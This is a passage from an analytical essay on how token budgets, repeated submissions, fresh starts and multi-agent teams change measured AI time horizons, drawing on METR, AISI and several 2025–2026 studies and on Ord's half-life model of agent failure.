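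AISI's own horizon chart uses a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses an 80% success threshold, and its longest task takes an expert 12 hours.

| Tested by | Model | Tokens per task | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research | GPT-5.3 Codex | 2 million | 3.1 hours at 50% |
| Lyptus Research | GPT-5.3 Codex | 10 million for tasks it had failed | 10.5 hours at 50% |
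| AISI | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.5 million | 16 minutes at 80% |
| AISI | Recent models | no cap | too long to calculate |

GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon more than tripled with five times the tokens, but the extra tokens probably account for only part of that gain. Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed, so the rerun could only raise its score. Some of those failures would have turned into successes on a second attempt even with the old budget. To separate the effect of more tokens from that of a second attempt, Lyptus would have had to rerun the failures at 2 million tokens as well.

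*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes an experiment by AISI and the security company Irregular that avoids this problem because each run continued for longer. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI concluded that horizons measured with smaller budgets had been too low.

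On software tasks, by contrast, METR found that quadrupling Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code, from 8 million to 32 million, barely changed its time horizon. The starting point may explain some of the difference, since 8 million tokens is close to where Lyptus stopped. The kind of task probably matters too. Someone trying to break into a system can keep trying new approaches and usually knows at once when one has worked, but an agent that hasn't noticed a fault in its program has no reason to keep working on it.

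AISI and METR also set budgets differently. AISI holds the budget fixed so that it can compare models over time, and it accepts that its horizons are too low, especially for recent models. Its chart therefore probably understates how fast models' full abilities are growing. METR sets a budget for each model and checks whether it was enough. Its results are closer to what a well-funded user could get, but part of their upward trend may reflect larger budgets. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the score across a wide range of budgets and comparing models at equal budgets. This would show both how models compare on the same budget and what they can do with a larger one, but it would cost more.

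### Telling a small budget from a limit of ability

The usual way to check whether a token budget is large enough is to plot score against tokens spent, as METR did for Claude Code. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the model could have scored higher with more tokens.

AISI's suite has six tasks that should take experts more than eight hours. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. With no cap, it also solved the sixth every time, so its earlier failures on that task were due to the token limit.

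McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as having levelled off if its score rose by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens between half the token budget and the full budget. By this test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on a set of security puzzles were still improving at 50 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving. On HealthBench, all six levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

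The threshold is sensitive to a few runs. Growth of 1 point per tenfold increase in budget is only 0.3 points between half the budget and all of it. With 86 TerminalBench tasks and five runs of each, two runs that succeed only in the second half of the budget are enough to class a model as still improving, and one is enough on the twelve FrontierMath problems. A borderline curve needs more runs before anyone draws strong conclusions from it.

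A flat curve can also have more than one cause. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, both the oldest and the newest of five models levelled off within 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, whereas Claude Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. The test set-up can also flatten a curve. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a cost study of security agents, replays finished runs with lower spending limits and finds almost no effect for DeepSeek v4 Pro on Cybench. But the original run already had a low limit, so the replay had hardly any high-budget work to remove, and the result is not evidence that the model cannot use a larger budget.

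In the AISI researchers' tests, 92–100% of unsolved runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench stopped because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer, so more tokens would have helped little. On TerminalBench, more than a third of unsolved runs used up their budget, another sign that 10 million tokens was not enough.

Replaying a run also assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way with a smaller token budget. That may not hold in METR's scaffolds, which show the agent how many tokens it has left, since an agent with few left might hurry. With that caveat, the results in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) support the budgets METR chose for the models and scaffolds it tested. Every model did better with more tokens, but most levelled off far below the limit. A different scaffold might have used the remaining tokens better.

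### More submissions and fresh starts

An agent can make extra attempts by submitting again within the same run, with everything it has learned so far, or by starting afresh. McFadyen and colleagues tested both. They let agents submit up to 999 times per run and stopped them after three or more equivalent answers in a row. In half the runs, the scaffold showed the agent whether each answer was right, and in the other half it confirmed only that the answer had been saved.

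Averaged over both halves, extra submissions raised scores by 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. The SWE-Bench Pro score rose from about 53% to 68%, which would double the time horizon on a curve as gradual as GPT-5's. Most of the gain came within three or four submissions on SWE-Bench Pro and within 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam.

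Feedback on whether an answer was right made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where extra submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. The gains without feedback overstate the agent's performance, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even though neither the agent nor a user would have known which one. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. SWE-Bench Pro scores did not fall, because models that reached a correct fix kept it.

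To test fresh starts, the researchers divided a fixed number of tokens among ten separate runs and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. Compared with one long run, this raised the score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. The gains were much smaller on tasks with files and programs to work on, at 3 points on SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath and 6 on TerminalBench. On these tasks, ten short runs overtook one long run only when the total budget was close to its maximum, because each run needs enough tokens to make progress.

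Newer models tended to gain less from fresh starts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Since the steps in METR's long tasks also build on earlier ones, one long run would probably lengthen a current model's horizon more than the same tokens split across several short runs.

### When the AI costs more than the person

A longer horizon is worth less if achieving it costs more than hiring someone. In METR's 2025 data, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have cost for the same task, assuming pay of $143.61 an hour, roughly that of a mid-level Google engineer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* takes this to mean there is room to spend more on each attempt. Runs with larger budgets have still cost much less than human labor. With AISI's limit of 50 million tokens,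 the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60, which is about 5% of an engineer's pay for eight hours.

These are costs per run, but a buyer also pays for failed runs. AISI and Irregular therefore use cost per success, the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. At a model's 50% horizon, it is twice the average cost of a run. With a very small budget, cost per success is high because almost no runs succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as the extra tokens go to runs that have already made a fatal mistake. The budget with the lowest cost per success does not necessarily give the longest horizon. A larger budget does not always raise the score, either. In *Beyond Success Rate*, it brought no meaningful improvement on a test of defensive security work.

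Someone also has to check which runs succeeded. When METR tried AI on real problems in its own code, the maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to judge each attempt, which cost about $8 at the same hourly rate. That is little compared with the cost of a day's work, but the maintainers could fix some of those problems themselves in five minutes. For those problems, judging two attempts would have cost more than having a maintainer write the fix.

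At the other end of the scale, gains get steadily more expensive. Suppose each doubling of the budget adds 5 percentage points to the success rate, in keeping with the pattern AISI found. Raising success from 40% to 60% on tasks of a given length would then take 16 times the budget. On a curve like GPT-5's, that improvement would make the horizon about 2.7 times as long. A person's pay for a task rises only in proportion to its length, so the AI's price advantage would eventually disappear.

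METR has proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the amount of spending at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value below that amount, and the person is better value above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and a separate estimate by Claude Opus 4.6 to put the human cost of a 1% speed-up at about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, though it considers the figure very uncertain.

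Six models then worked on an entry from March 2026 that volunteers had already improved many times, each with up to $10,000 for computing and running costs. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At METR's rate, contributors would have charged around $3,750 for the 1.5% gain, less than half the cost of a run that used its full budget. The Decoder cautions that the newest models could change these results. The contest is also hard for an AI because volunteers had made the easy improvements long before the models started.

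## Do planners, workers and subagents outperform a single agent?

An evaluator with a larger budget can run several agents that divide the work, instead of running one agent for longer. Teams do well on questions that need many separate searches, but they often do worse than a single agent when each step depends on the one before. In many published comparisons, the team used more tokens than the single agent, so it is hard to tell how much the teamwork itself added.

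### Four ways to divide the work

The simplest arrangement is a planner followed by an executor. The model writes a plan without using any tools, and a fresh session carries it out. To find the shop owner's missing forty dollars, the plan might be to compare each month's total with the bank's, then check each entry in the months that don't match. Planning first should stop the agent from using up its tokens on its first idea, such as a duplicated refund.

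A planner can also give parts of the plan to several workers that run in parallel. Twelve workers could each check one month's files and report the entries that look wrong. The system gets through more files in the same time, and no worker has to read more than a twelfth of them.

Some scaffolds pair an actor with a rater to catch mistakes that a single agent does not notice. The actor does the work, and the rater, running in a separate session, either accepts the result or sends it back. METR's Triframe rates proposals before every action, while other scaffolds rate only finished subtasks.

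Finally, a lead agent can start subagents, giving each one question and an empty history. Each subagent returns a short answer rather than everything it read. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that models use their history less well as it grows (context rot), and that a lead agent keeps its own history short by delegating. Of the four arrangements, this one is the most obviously relevant to time horizons, because long tasks produce long histories.

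### What dividing the work costs

Every hand-over can lose information. The worker checking March's payments will flag one to an unknown supplier if nobody has passed on that an old supplier changed its name in February. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a tool in which a lead agent starts subagents to search the web. In early versions, the lead agent gave instructions as vague as "research the semiconductor shortage", so one subagent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. The lead agent also started 50 subagents for some simple queries. Anthropic now prompts it to give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

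Instructions that were good at the start can also become outdated as a subagent works. In most systems, a subagent keeps its original goal and tools until it finishes, even if it discovers halfway that the goal makes no sense. Feng and colleagues point out that this wastes steps and passes local errors on to the rest of the task. In their system, a subagent can pause and ask the lead agent for a different goal, other tools or a larger budget. On research, digital-assistant and software tasks, this raised success rates by an average of 9.1% relative to the strongest alternative they tested. That would lift a 50% success rate to about 55%.

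Teams also use more tokens. Anthropic reports that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, which is nearly four times the single agent's use. In the web-development tasks of *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, but the total kept rising as the team grew.

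In return, a team can save a lot of time. Running subagents and their tools in parallel cut the time for complex queries by up to 90% in Anthropic's system. Time horizons don't measure this speedup.

### Which tasks gain and which lose

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on up to six benchmarks each. Every model worked alone and in four kinds of team, which made 260 combinations. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, a lead agent assigns the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree. A hybrid team has a lead agent but also lets the workers exchange messages. The table shows average success rates.

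| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralised) |
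| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

The average change across all teams and benchmarks was a loss of 0.3%, but individual results varied very widely. If success rates fell as gradually with task length as GPT-5's do, the best team's gain on Finance Agent would make the time horizon about four times as long. On PlanCraft, even the best team's loss would shorten it by two-thirds.

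The transcripts show why. In Finance Agent, one agent can read the news about a merger while a second goes through company filings and a third works out the effect on operations. A lead agent then combines the findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent makes a diorite wall by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks and crafting the wall. A centralised team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although every agent could already see the inventory.

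METR leaves out tasks that are trivial to split up, so its suite probably contains less of the work that suits teams best. Of the six benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench are the closest to METR's tasks, and no kind of team did noticeably better than a single agent on either. But Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks from each, so the margin of error for any one model in any one team was about 20 percentage points either way. Averaging over eight models reduces this error only partly, because all eight attempted the same 20 tasks.

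Kim and colleagues also propose, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. If the rule held for METR's suite, teams would help little at a model's 50% horizon and more on longer tasks. But the evidence for the rule is weak. The statistical effect behind it was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for there being only six benchmarks. The averages in the table don't fit it neatly either. Teams gained almost nothing on Terminal-Bench, where a single agent solved 34% of the tasks, and a little on WorkBench, where it solved 63%.

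Having an agent check the work mattered more consistently. The independent team, in which no agent checks the others' work, came last on five of the six benchmarks. From the transcripts, Kim and colleagues estimate that independent teams amplified errors 17-fold and centralised teams about 4-fold. These figures measure the extra work that errors caused during a run. The difference in final results was smaller, with independent teams failing on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%. A lead agent can even reduce the loss of context, although hand-overs are supposed to cause it. Centralised teams dropped facts they had already established in 8% of cases, compared with 16–25% for single agents.

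Kim and colleagues state that every system used the same total number of tokens, an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. Yet they also report that single agents achieved about three times as many successes per token as centralised teams, with almost the same overall success rate. This is possible only if the teams used about three times as many tokens. Perhaps the limits were equal and the single agents stopped sooner. In that case, the PlanCraft results are stronger evidence against teams, because the teams did worse despite using more tokens, and some of the teams' gain on Finance Agent may come from the extra tokens.

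Either way, 4,800 tokens is very little compared with the 8 million METR allowed Opus 4.5 per attempt, though the two counts may not cover the same things. A history this short fits easily into a model's context window, so fresh memory had hardly any chance to help in these tests.

### Gains from teamwork and gains from tokens

The best-known result in favour of teams comes from an internal test of Anthropic's research system, in which Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. This is a relative gain, such as a rise from 40% to 76%. One task was to list all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answer by dividing the work among subagents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

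Anthropic does not say whether the single agent had as many tokens as the team, and its figures for typical use suggest that the single agent had far fewer. Anthropic says teams help mainly because they can use as many tokens as the problem requires. In its analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. That figure is a correlation, and the team's advantage was measured on a different test, so it does not show that tokens account for 80% of the advantage.

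The comparison is defensible if only the team can make good use of four times the tokens, because a single agent's context window fills up. This argument was more convincing in mid-2025, before McFadyen and colleagues showed that a single agent that summarises its own history can benefit from millions of tokens, at least on some benchmarks.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared a single agent with five kinds of team, including debates and parallel workers, on questions whose answers require combining several facts. The tests used Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini models and gave every system the same budget of thinking tokens. The single agent matched or beat the teams, except when the model's use of its context had badly deteriorated.

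That exception matters for time horizons because context rot gets worse as the history grows, and the questions in this test are short compared with a day of debugging. The result is good evidence that extra agents add little when one agent can keep track of the whole problem. On tasks long enough to make that difficult, a team might still outperform a single agent using the same number of tokens.

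### A team that won with fewer output tokens

More tokens cannot explain every gain. Starace compared ReAct, a planner followed by an executor, and a team of planner, actor and rater on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5. Each model had three attempts per setup at each of 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder ones from Level 2. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished.

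The table shows how many percentage points the team gained over ReAct at Level 2. A software fault stopped many of the Claude runs, so the last column leaves out the runs it affected.

| Model | All runs, faults counted as failures | Without the faulty runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | at most 10 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 6 |
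| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 2 |

Only Anthropic's models gained more than chance could explain. At Level 1, the team had no reliable advantage for any model when all runs were counted, and Opus scored highest in plain ReAct, at 83%. The choice among all three scaffolds made a 17-point difference for Gemini on Level 2, more than the table suggests.

The fault occurred when Anthropic's interface returned an error code that its published software could not read. It mostly affected runs in the two scaffolds with a planner, so counting those runs as failures makes the team look worse than it was. Leaving them out may make the team look better than it was, if the fault occurred more often on harder questions. The team's real gain for Opus is probably between 14 and 28 points.

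At Level 2, the team outperformed ReAct while writing fewer output tokens, an average of 3,100 per attempt compared with 4,800. It also made fewer tool calls, 9 compared with 22. The token counts exclude the tokens the models read, which providers record in different ways.

It is less clear that the team did better because it was a team. With the faulty runs excluded, the planner and executor raised Opus's odds of success by a factor of about 3.6, and the full team, which added a rater, raised them by about 3.3, so the rater seems to have added nothing. Both scaffolds had a plan, but they also had a web-search tool and a text editor, whereas ReAct had a web browser and no editor, so the better results could come from the plan or the tools. ReAct might also have caught up if the models' reasoning mode had been on.

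Recovery from mistakes fits the same pattern. After at least one tool error at Level 2, the team still reached the right answer 57% of the time, compared with 51% for the planner and executor without a rater to catch the error, and 38% for ReAct.

Even the plan helped unevenly. Gemini scored 86% at Level 2 with the planner and executor and 75% with the full team, which also cost nearly twice as much per correct answer. Haiku, the smallest Claude model, fell to 23% on the easier questions when it had to follow a plan. Starace had predicted that planning would help most on questions with attached files. One of ten comparisons supported this, and it no longer did when the faulty runs were excluded.

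### Removing the parts of a team one by one

Removing a team's components one at a time should show which are responsible for any improvement. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *HTN-Orchestrate* with a system they built to combine all the arrangements above. A planner breaks the task into subtasks and tracks the dependencies between them. A local lead agent handles each subtask by sending out researchers and verifiers. If the plan fails, the planner can make one new plan using the evidence collected so far.

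The planner waits for early results before it plans the later steps. In one example, the task was to find the year a station began broadcasting, starting from an author of a 1993 role-playing-game supplement and going through a children's book and his father's radio programme. The first subtask returned the supplement's four authors. The planner then wrote a subtask to check which of the four had published a children's book in 2015, rather than searching for children's authors in general.

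Every system in the next table used the same model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. ReAct and DeepSeek Harness are single agents. Agent Team has a lead agent that dispatches subagents in parallel but keeps no explicit plan of the dependencies between tasks.

| Benchmark | ReAct | DeepSeek Harness | Agent Team | HTN-Orchestrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web research) | 73.9 | 80.3 | 87.3 | 89.7 |
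| FrontierScience-Research | 25.0 | 31.7 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 74.0 | 76.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| SUPERChem (chemistry) | 65.2 | 66.8 | 68.8 | 73.4 |
| PRL-Bench (physics research) | 36.1 | 39.9 | 35.8 | 46.0 |

The size of a team's advantage depends on which single agent it is compared with. HTN-Orchestrate leads ReAct by 16 points on BrowseComp but DeepSeek Harness by only 9. Agent Team scored below DeepSeek Harness on two of the five benchmarks. Apodex, the company that makes Agent Team and this version of ReAct, supported the work.

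For the ablations, as researchers call tests with one feature removed, Deng and colleagues used 200 BrowseComp questions.

| Version | Correct answers | Workers per question | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 184 | 23.2 | 58 |
| Whole plan made in advance | 181 | 24.8 | 68 |
| One worker per subtask | 179 | 6.1 | 28 |
| No new plan after a failure | 179 | 19.0 | 47 |

Each feature added three to five correct answers on 200 questions, which could easily be luck. The full system correctly answered 12 questions that the one-worker version missed, and missed 7 that the one-worker version got right. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about a third of the time.

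The full system answered 26 more of the 200 questions correctly than ReAct did. With only one worker per subtask, its lead was still 21 questions, and it used about a quarter of the workers and half the time. Dividing the question into subtasks therefore seems to have helped much more than putting several workers on each one. Extra tokens may also explain the lead. The published settings include no token budget shared by all the systems, and even the one-worker version started six sessions per question, each with up to 70 turns.

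### A horizon that lengthens

Most of these studies report an average score over tasks of mixed length, so they cannot show whether a team can finish longer tasks than a single agent. *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, provides more direct evidence. Its 145 tasks require between one and ten subgoals, such as putting a carrot on a plate, and most belong to series in which a longer task repeats a shorter one and adds to it. Each system made 2,024 attempts in simulation.

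The basic system is a robot policy, a model that turns camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. It was trained on short tasks. The orchestrated versions add a language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, that splits the instruction into subgoals and sends them to the policy one at a time. One version moves to the next subgoal whenever the gripper opens after holding something. Another first has the language model check the camera image to confirm that the object is in place, and tries again if it is not. For reference, the researchers also gave the policy perfect subgoals and checks taken from the simulator. The table pools the results from all three sets of tasks.

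| Subgoals | Policy alone | With a plan | With a plan and visual checks | With perfect subgoals and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 81% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 27% | 55% | 58% | 65% |
| 3 | 7% | 29% | 36% | 43% |
| 4 | 4% | 14% | 20% | 26% |
| 5 | 0% | 7% | 8% | 11% |

Linear interpolation between neighbouring rows gives a 50% horizon of roughly 1.6 subgoals for the policy alone, 2.2 with a plan, and 2.4 with a plan and visual checks. The plan and checks together thus lengthened the 50% horizon by about half. The 80% horizon stayed at about one subgoal, because splitting up the instruction doesn't help with a task that has only one part.

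Even with perfect subgoals and checks, the horizon would rise only to about 2.7, because better planning can't fix the arm's failures to reach or hold the object. In a small test, the improvement carried over to real robots. Success on tasks with several subgoals rose from 1% to 31% on one robot and from 6% to 58% on another.

The comparison held the robot's working time constant but not the computation, since the policy on its own used no language model, while the orchestrated versions had help from a much more general model. *LADDER* therefore shows the effect of having a capable planner direct a limited worker, not of adding copies of the same model. In GPT-Policy, another system in the test, a single agent running on GPT-6 Astra chose every arm movement itself. It still succeeded about half the time with five or six subgoals. Exact depth information from the simulator helped it, but replacing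 the weak worker seems to have extended the horizon far more than supervising it did.

### METR-style horizons for teams

None of these studies measured a METR-style horizon, based on human task lengths, for the same model with and without a team of agents. It is unclear whether anyone has. METR's comparison of Claude Code with ReAct comes closest, but Claude Code uses subagents only when its main agent chooses to. The near-equal horizons METR found are therefore weak evidence about systems that split every long task among several agents.

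## Can a system's horizon be calculated from a single agent's?

Without a direct measurement, one could try to calculate a system's time horizon from that of the agent inside it. Under generous assumptions, a simple calculation extends a two-hour horizon to 27 hours. Those assumptions are doubtful, because the gain comes from catching failed work and trying again, and METR's data suggest that an agent often fails the same task every time.

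### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. An agent with a 50% horizon of *H* then completes a task of length *t* with probability

```
2^(−t/H)
```

*H* works like a radioactive half-life, so doubling a task's length squares the agent's chance of success. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks, 6% of eight-hour tasks and 0.4% of sixteen-hour tasks.

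The model would make sense if a long task were a chain of smaller ones that all had to succeed, and if agents rarely recovered from mistakes. It would also explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. If the agent has a 50% chance of finishing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The half-life also determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one-seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. GPT-5 fits less well, since its 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes and METR measured 25. But a reply in tdko's thread gives a 95% interval of 8 to 65 minutes for METR's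 80% figure, so 44 minutes is possible.

### Splitting, checking and retrying

Suppose an agent with a two-hour horizon faces a sixteen-hour task, which a planner divides into sixteen one-hour pieces. Nobody checks the pieces, and each gets one try.

```
one piece:       2^(−1/2)  = 70.7%
sixteen pieces:  0.707^16  = 0.4%
whole task:      2^(−16/2) = 0.4%
```

Dividing the task does not raise the overall success rate, because the pieces' success rates multiply to the rate for the whole task. This is true however the task is divided.

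Now add a perfect checker, which always knows whether a piece is right, and let the agent try each piece up to three times.

```
one try fails:            1 − 0.707   = 29.3%
three tries all fail:     0.293^3     = 2.5%
piece succeeds in three:  1 − 0.025   = 97.5%
all sixteen succeed:      0.975^16    = about 67%
```

The system's 50% horizon would be about 27 hours, since it has an even chance of getting through 27 such pieces. Trying all sixteen pieces takes only about 22 attempts on average, because most pieces succeed the first time. Retrying the whole task instead would take about 280 attempts, each sixteen hours long, to reach the same 67% chance of success. Splitting the task saves work because only the failed pieces need repeating, and the checker identifies them.

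Smaller pieces therefore look better, but only down to a certain size. In the table below, the second column includes no extra time for dividing the work. The third adds 15 minutes to each piece for reading the instructions and fitting the result to the rest.

| Pieces | Success with up to three tries each | With 15 extra minutes per piece |
|---|---|---|
| One of 16 hours (undivided) | 1% | 1% |
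| 4 of 4 hours | 11% | 9% |
| 8 of 2 hours | 34% | 25% |
| 16 of 1 hour | 67% | 49% |
| 32 of half an hour | 88% | 68% |

All of this assumes that the agent can do every piece. Suppose it can never do 5% of pieces, however often it tries, and still has a 70.7% chance of completing any other piece on each try. It now completes a piece within three tries with probability 0.95 × 0.975, or 92.6%, and completes all sixteen with probability 0.926^16, or about 29%. The horizon falls from 27 hours to nine. More tries would help only a little, because there is just a 44% chance (0.95^16) that the agent can do all sixteen pieces. Even with unlimited tries, the horizon could not exceed 13.5 hours.

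### Four attempts at the whole task

METR's logistic curve falls more gradually than Ord's on long tasks, so it predicts an even larger gain from retries. Fitting the curve to GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons gives a slope, *β*, of about 0.815. If GPT-5 makes four independent attempts at each task and a perfect checker picks out any correct result, the new 50% horizon is the task length at which all four attempts fail half the time.

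```
chance that one attempt fails:     0.5^(1/4)             = 84.1%
chance that one attempt succeeds:  1 − 0.841             = 15.9%
odds against one attempt:          0.841 / 0.159         = 5.29
task length:                       2h17m × 5.29^(1/0.815)
                                   = 2h17m × 7.7         = 17.6 hours
```

Four attempts would seem to raise a system's time horizon from two hours to two working days, or 16 hours. Ord's curve gives only about six hours for the same four attempts, so nearly two-thirds of the 16 hours comes from the choice of curve.

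The slope is also poorly known. If the 50% horizon is held fixed and the 80% horizon moves to either end of its 95% interval, the calculated horizon changes from 17.6 hours to either 69 hours or less than six. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose 55% on METR's enlarged task suite, and with the slope unchanged, that rise alone would lift the 17.6 hours to more than 27.

The larger error is the assumption of independence, since GPT-5 always solves about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always fails another third. With independent attempts, four tries would solve 94% of these tasks. If the third that always failed continued to fail, and every task in the third with mixed results had an even chance on each run, four tries would solve 65%:

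```
1/3 + 1/3 × (1 − 0.5^4) + 0 = 65%
```

A curve with GPT-5's slope that passes through 65% at 2 hours 17 minutes reaches 50% at about 4.8 hours. That figure is probably too high, because the mixed tasks probably don't all have even odds. If their chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the horizon is under four hours. Four attempts would then roughly double GPT-5's horizon instead of multiplying it by nearly eight.

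METR's other models show much the same pattern. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites figures from Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis showing that when one AI ran several times on one task, all its runs had the same result in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent, this would happen in about 60% of cases, which is already high because many tasks are very easy or very hard for a given AI. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of a stricter horizon, the task length at which four runs out of four succeed half the time. It was 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary horizon on average, whereas independent runs would make it 7.7 times shorter on a curve like GPT-5's. If four attempts lengthen the horizon by about the same factor as requiring four successes shortens it, they would give GPT-5 a horizon of roughly five hours, close to the estimate from its thirds.

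### Does the failure rate stay constant?

At first the evidence for a constant failure rate was mostly its simplicity. Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents and found that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, with one adjustable number instead of two. The human results fitted worse. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would predict about 0.4% success on twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Perhaps people are better than the agents at correcting earlier mistakes. The human curve also pools people of different ability, which would also make success fall more slowly than a constant rate predicts.

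In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate for AI agents too. The evidence came from a more flexible formula fitted to METR's data:

```
2^(−(t/H)^k)
```

When *k* is 1, this is the original model. The failure rate falls as a task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The fitted *k* was below 1 for every AI, usually around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The formula's predictions at high success rates are very uncertain, because it fits the data about as well as METR's curve but puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what that curve implies.

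The direction matters when dividing up a task. If an agent is most likely to fail early, perhaps by misunderstanding the problem, splitting the task into sixteen fresh sessions repeats that early risk sixteen times. If its work gets worse as the session goes on, fresh sessions should help even when nobody checks their results. The table applies the formula to the sixteen-hour task and the agent with a two-hour horizon. The value of 1.5 in the last row is only an illustration.

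| Failure rate during a task | Whole task, one try | Sixteen pieces, one try each | Sixteen pieces, up to three tries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls (*k* = 0.6) | 9% | 0.07% | 44% |
| Constant (*k* = 1) | 0.4% | 0.4% | 67% |
| Rises (*k* = 1.5) | below 0.001% | 2% | 85% |

Splitting alone can therefore do serious harm or some good, depending on *k*. Splitting with a perfect checker and retries helps in every row.

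The fits do not establish which row is right. Suppose that, for some agent, half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half four hours. The agent succeeds on 28% of four-hour tasks and 13% of eight-hour tasks. A single constant rate would predict 8% at eight hours, so the failure rate seems to fall with task length, though it is constant within every task. This happens because the long tasks the agent completes are mostly the easier kind. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that any METR-style curve with a slope *β* of 1 or less could come from a mix of tasks with constant failure rates, and that the same curve could also come from tasks whose failure rates rise.

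Repeated runs can avoid the problem. If each task has a constant failure rate, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once on a two-hour task of the same kind. Zhao compared the two in METR's data and found that, for the typical frontier model on the original suite, two successes were about as likely as one success on a task only 1.3 times as long. This suggests that the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's revised view.

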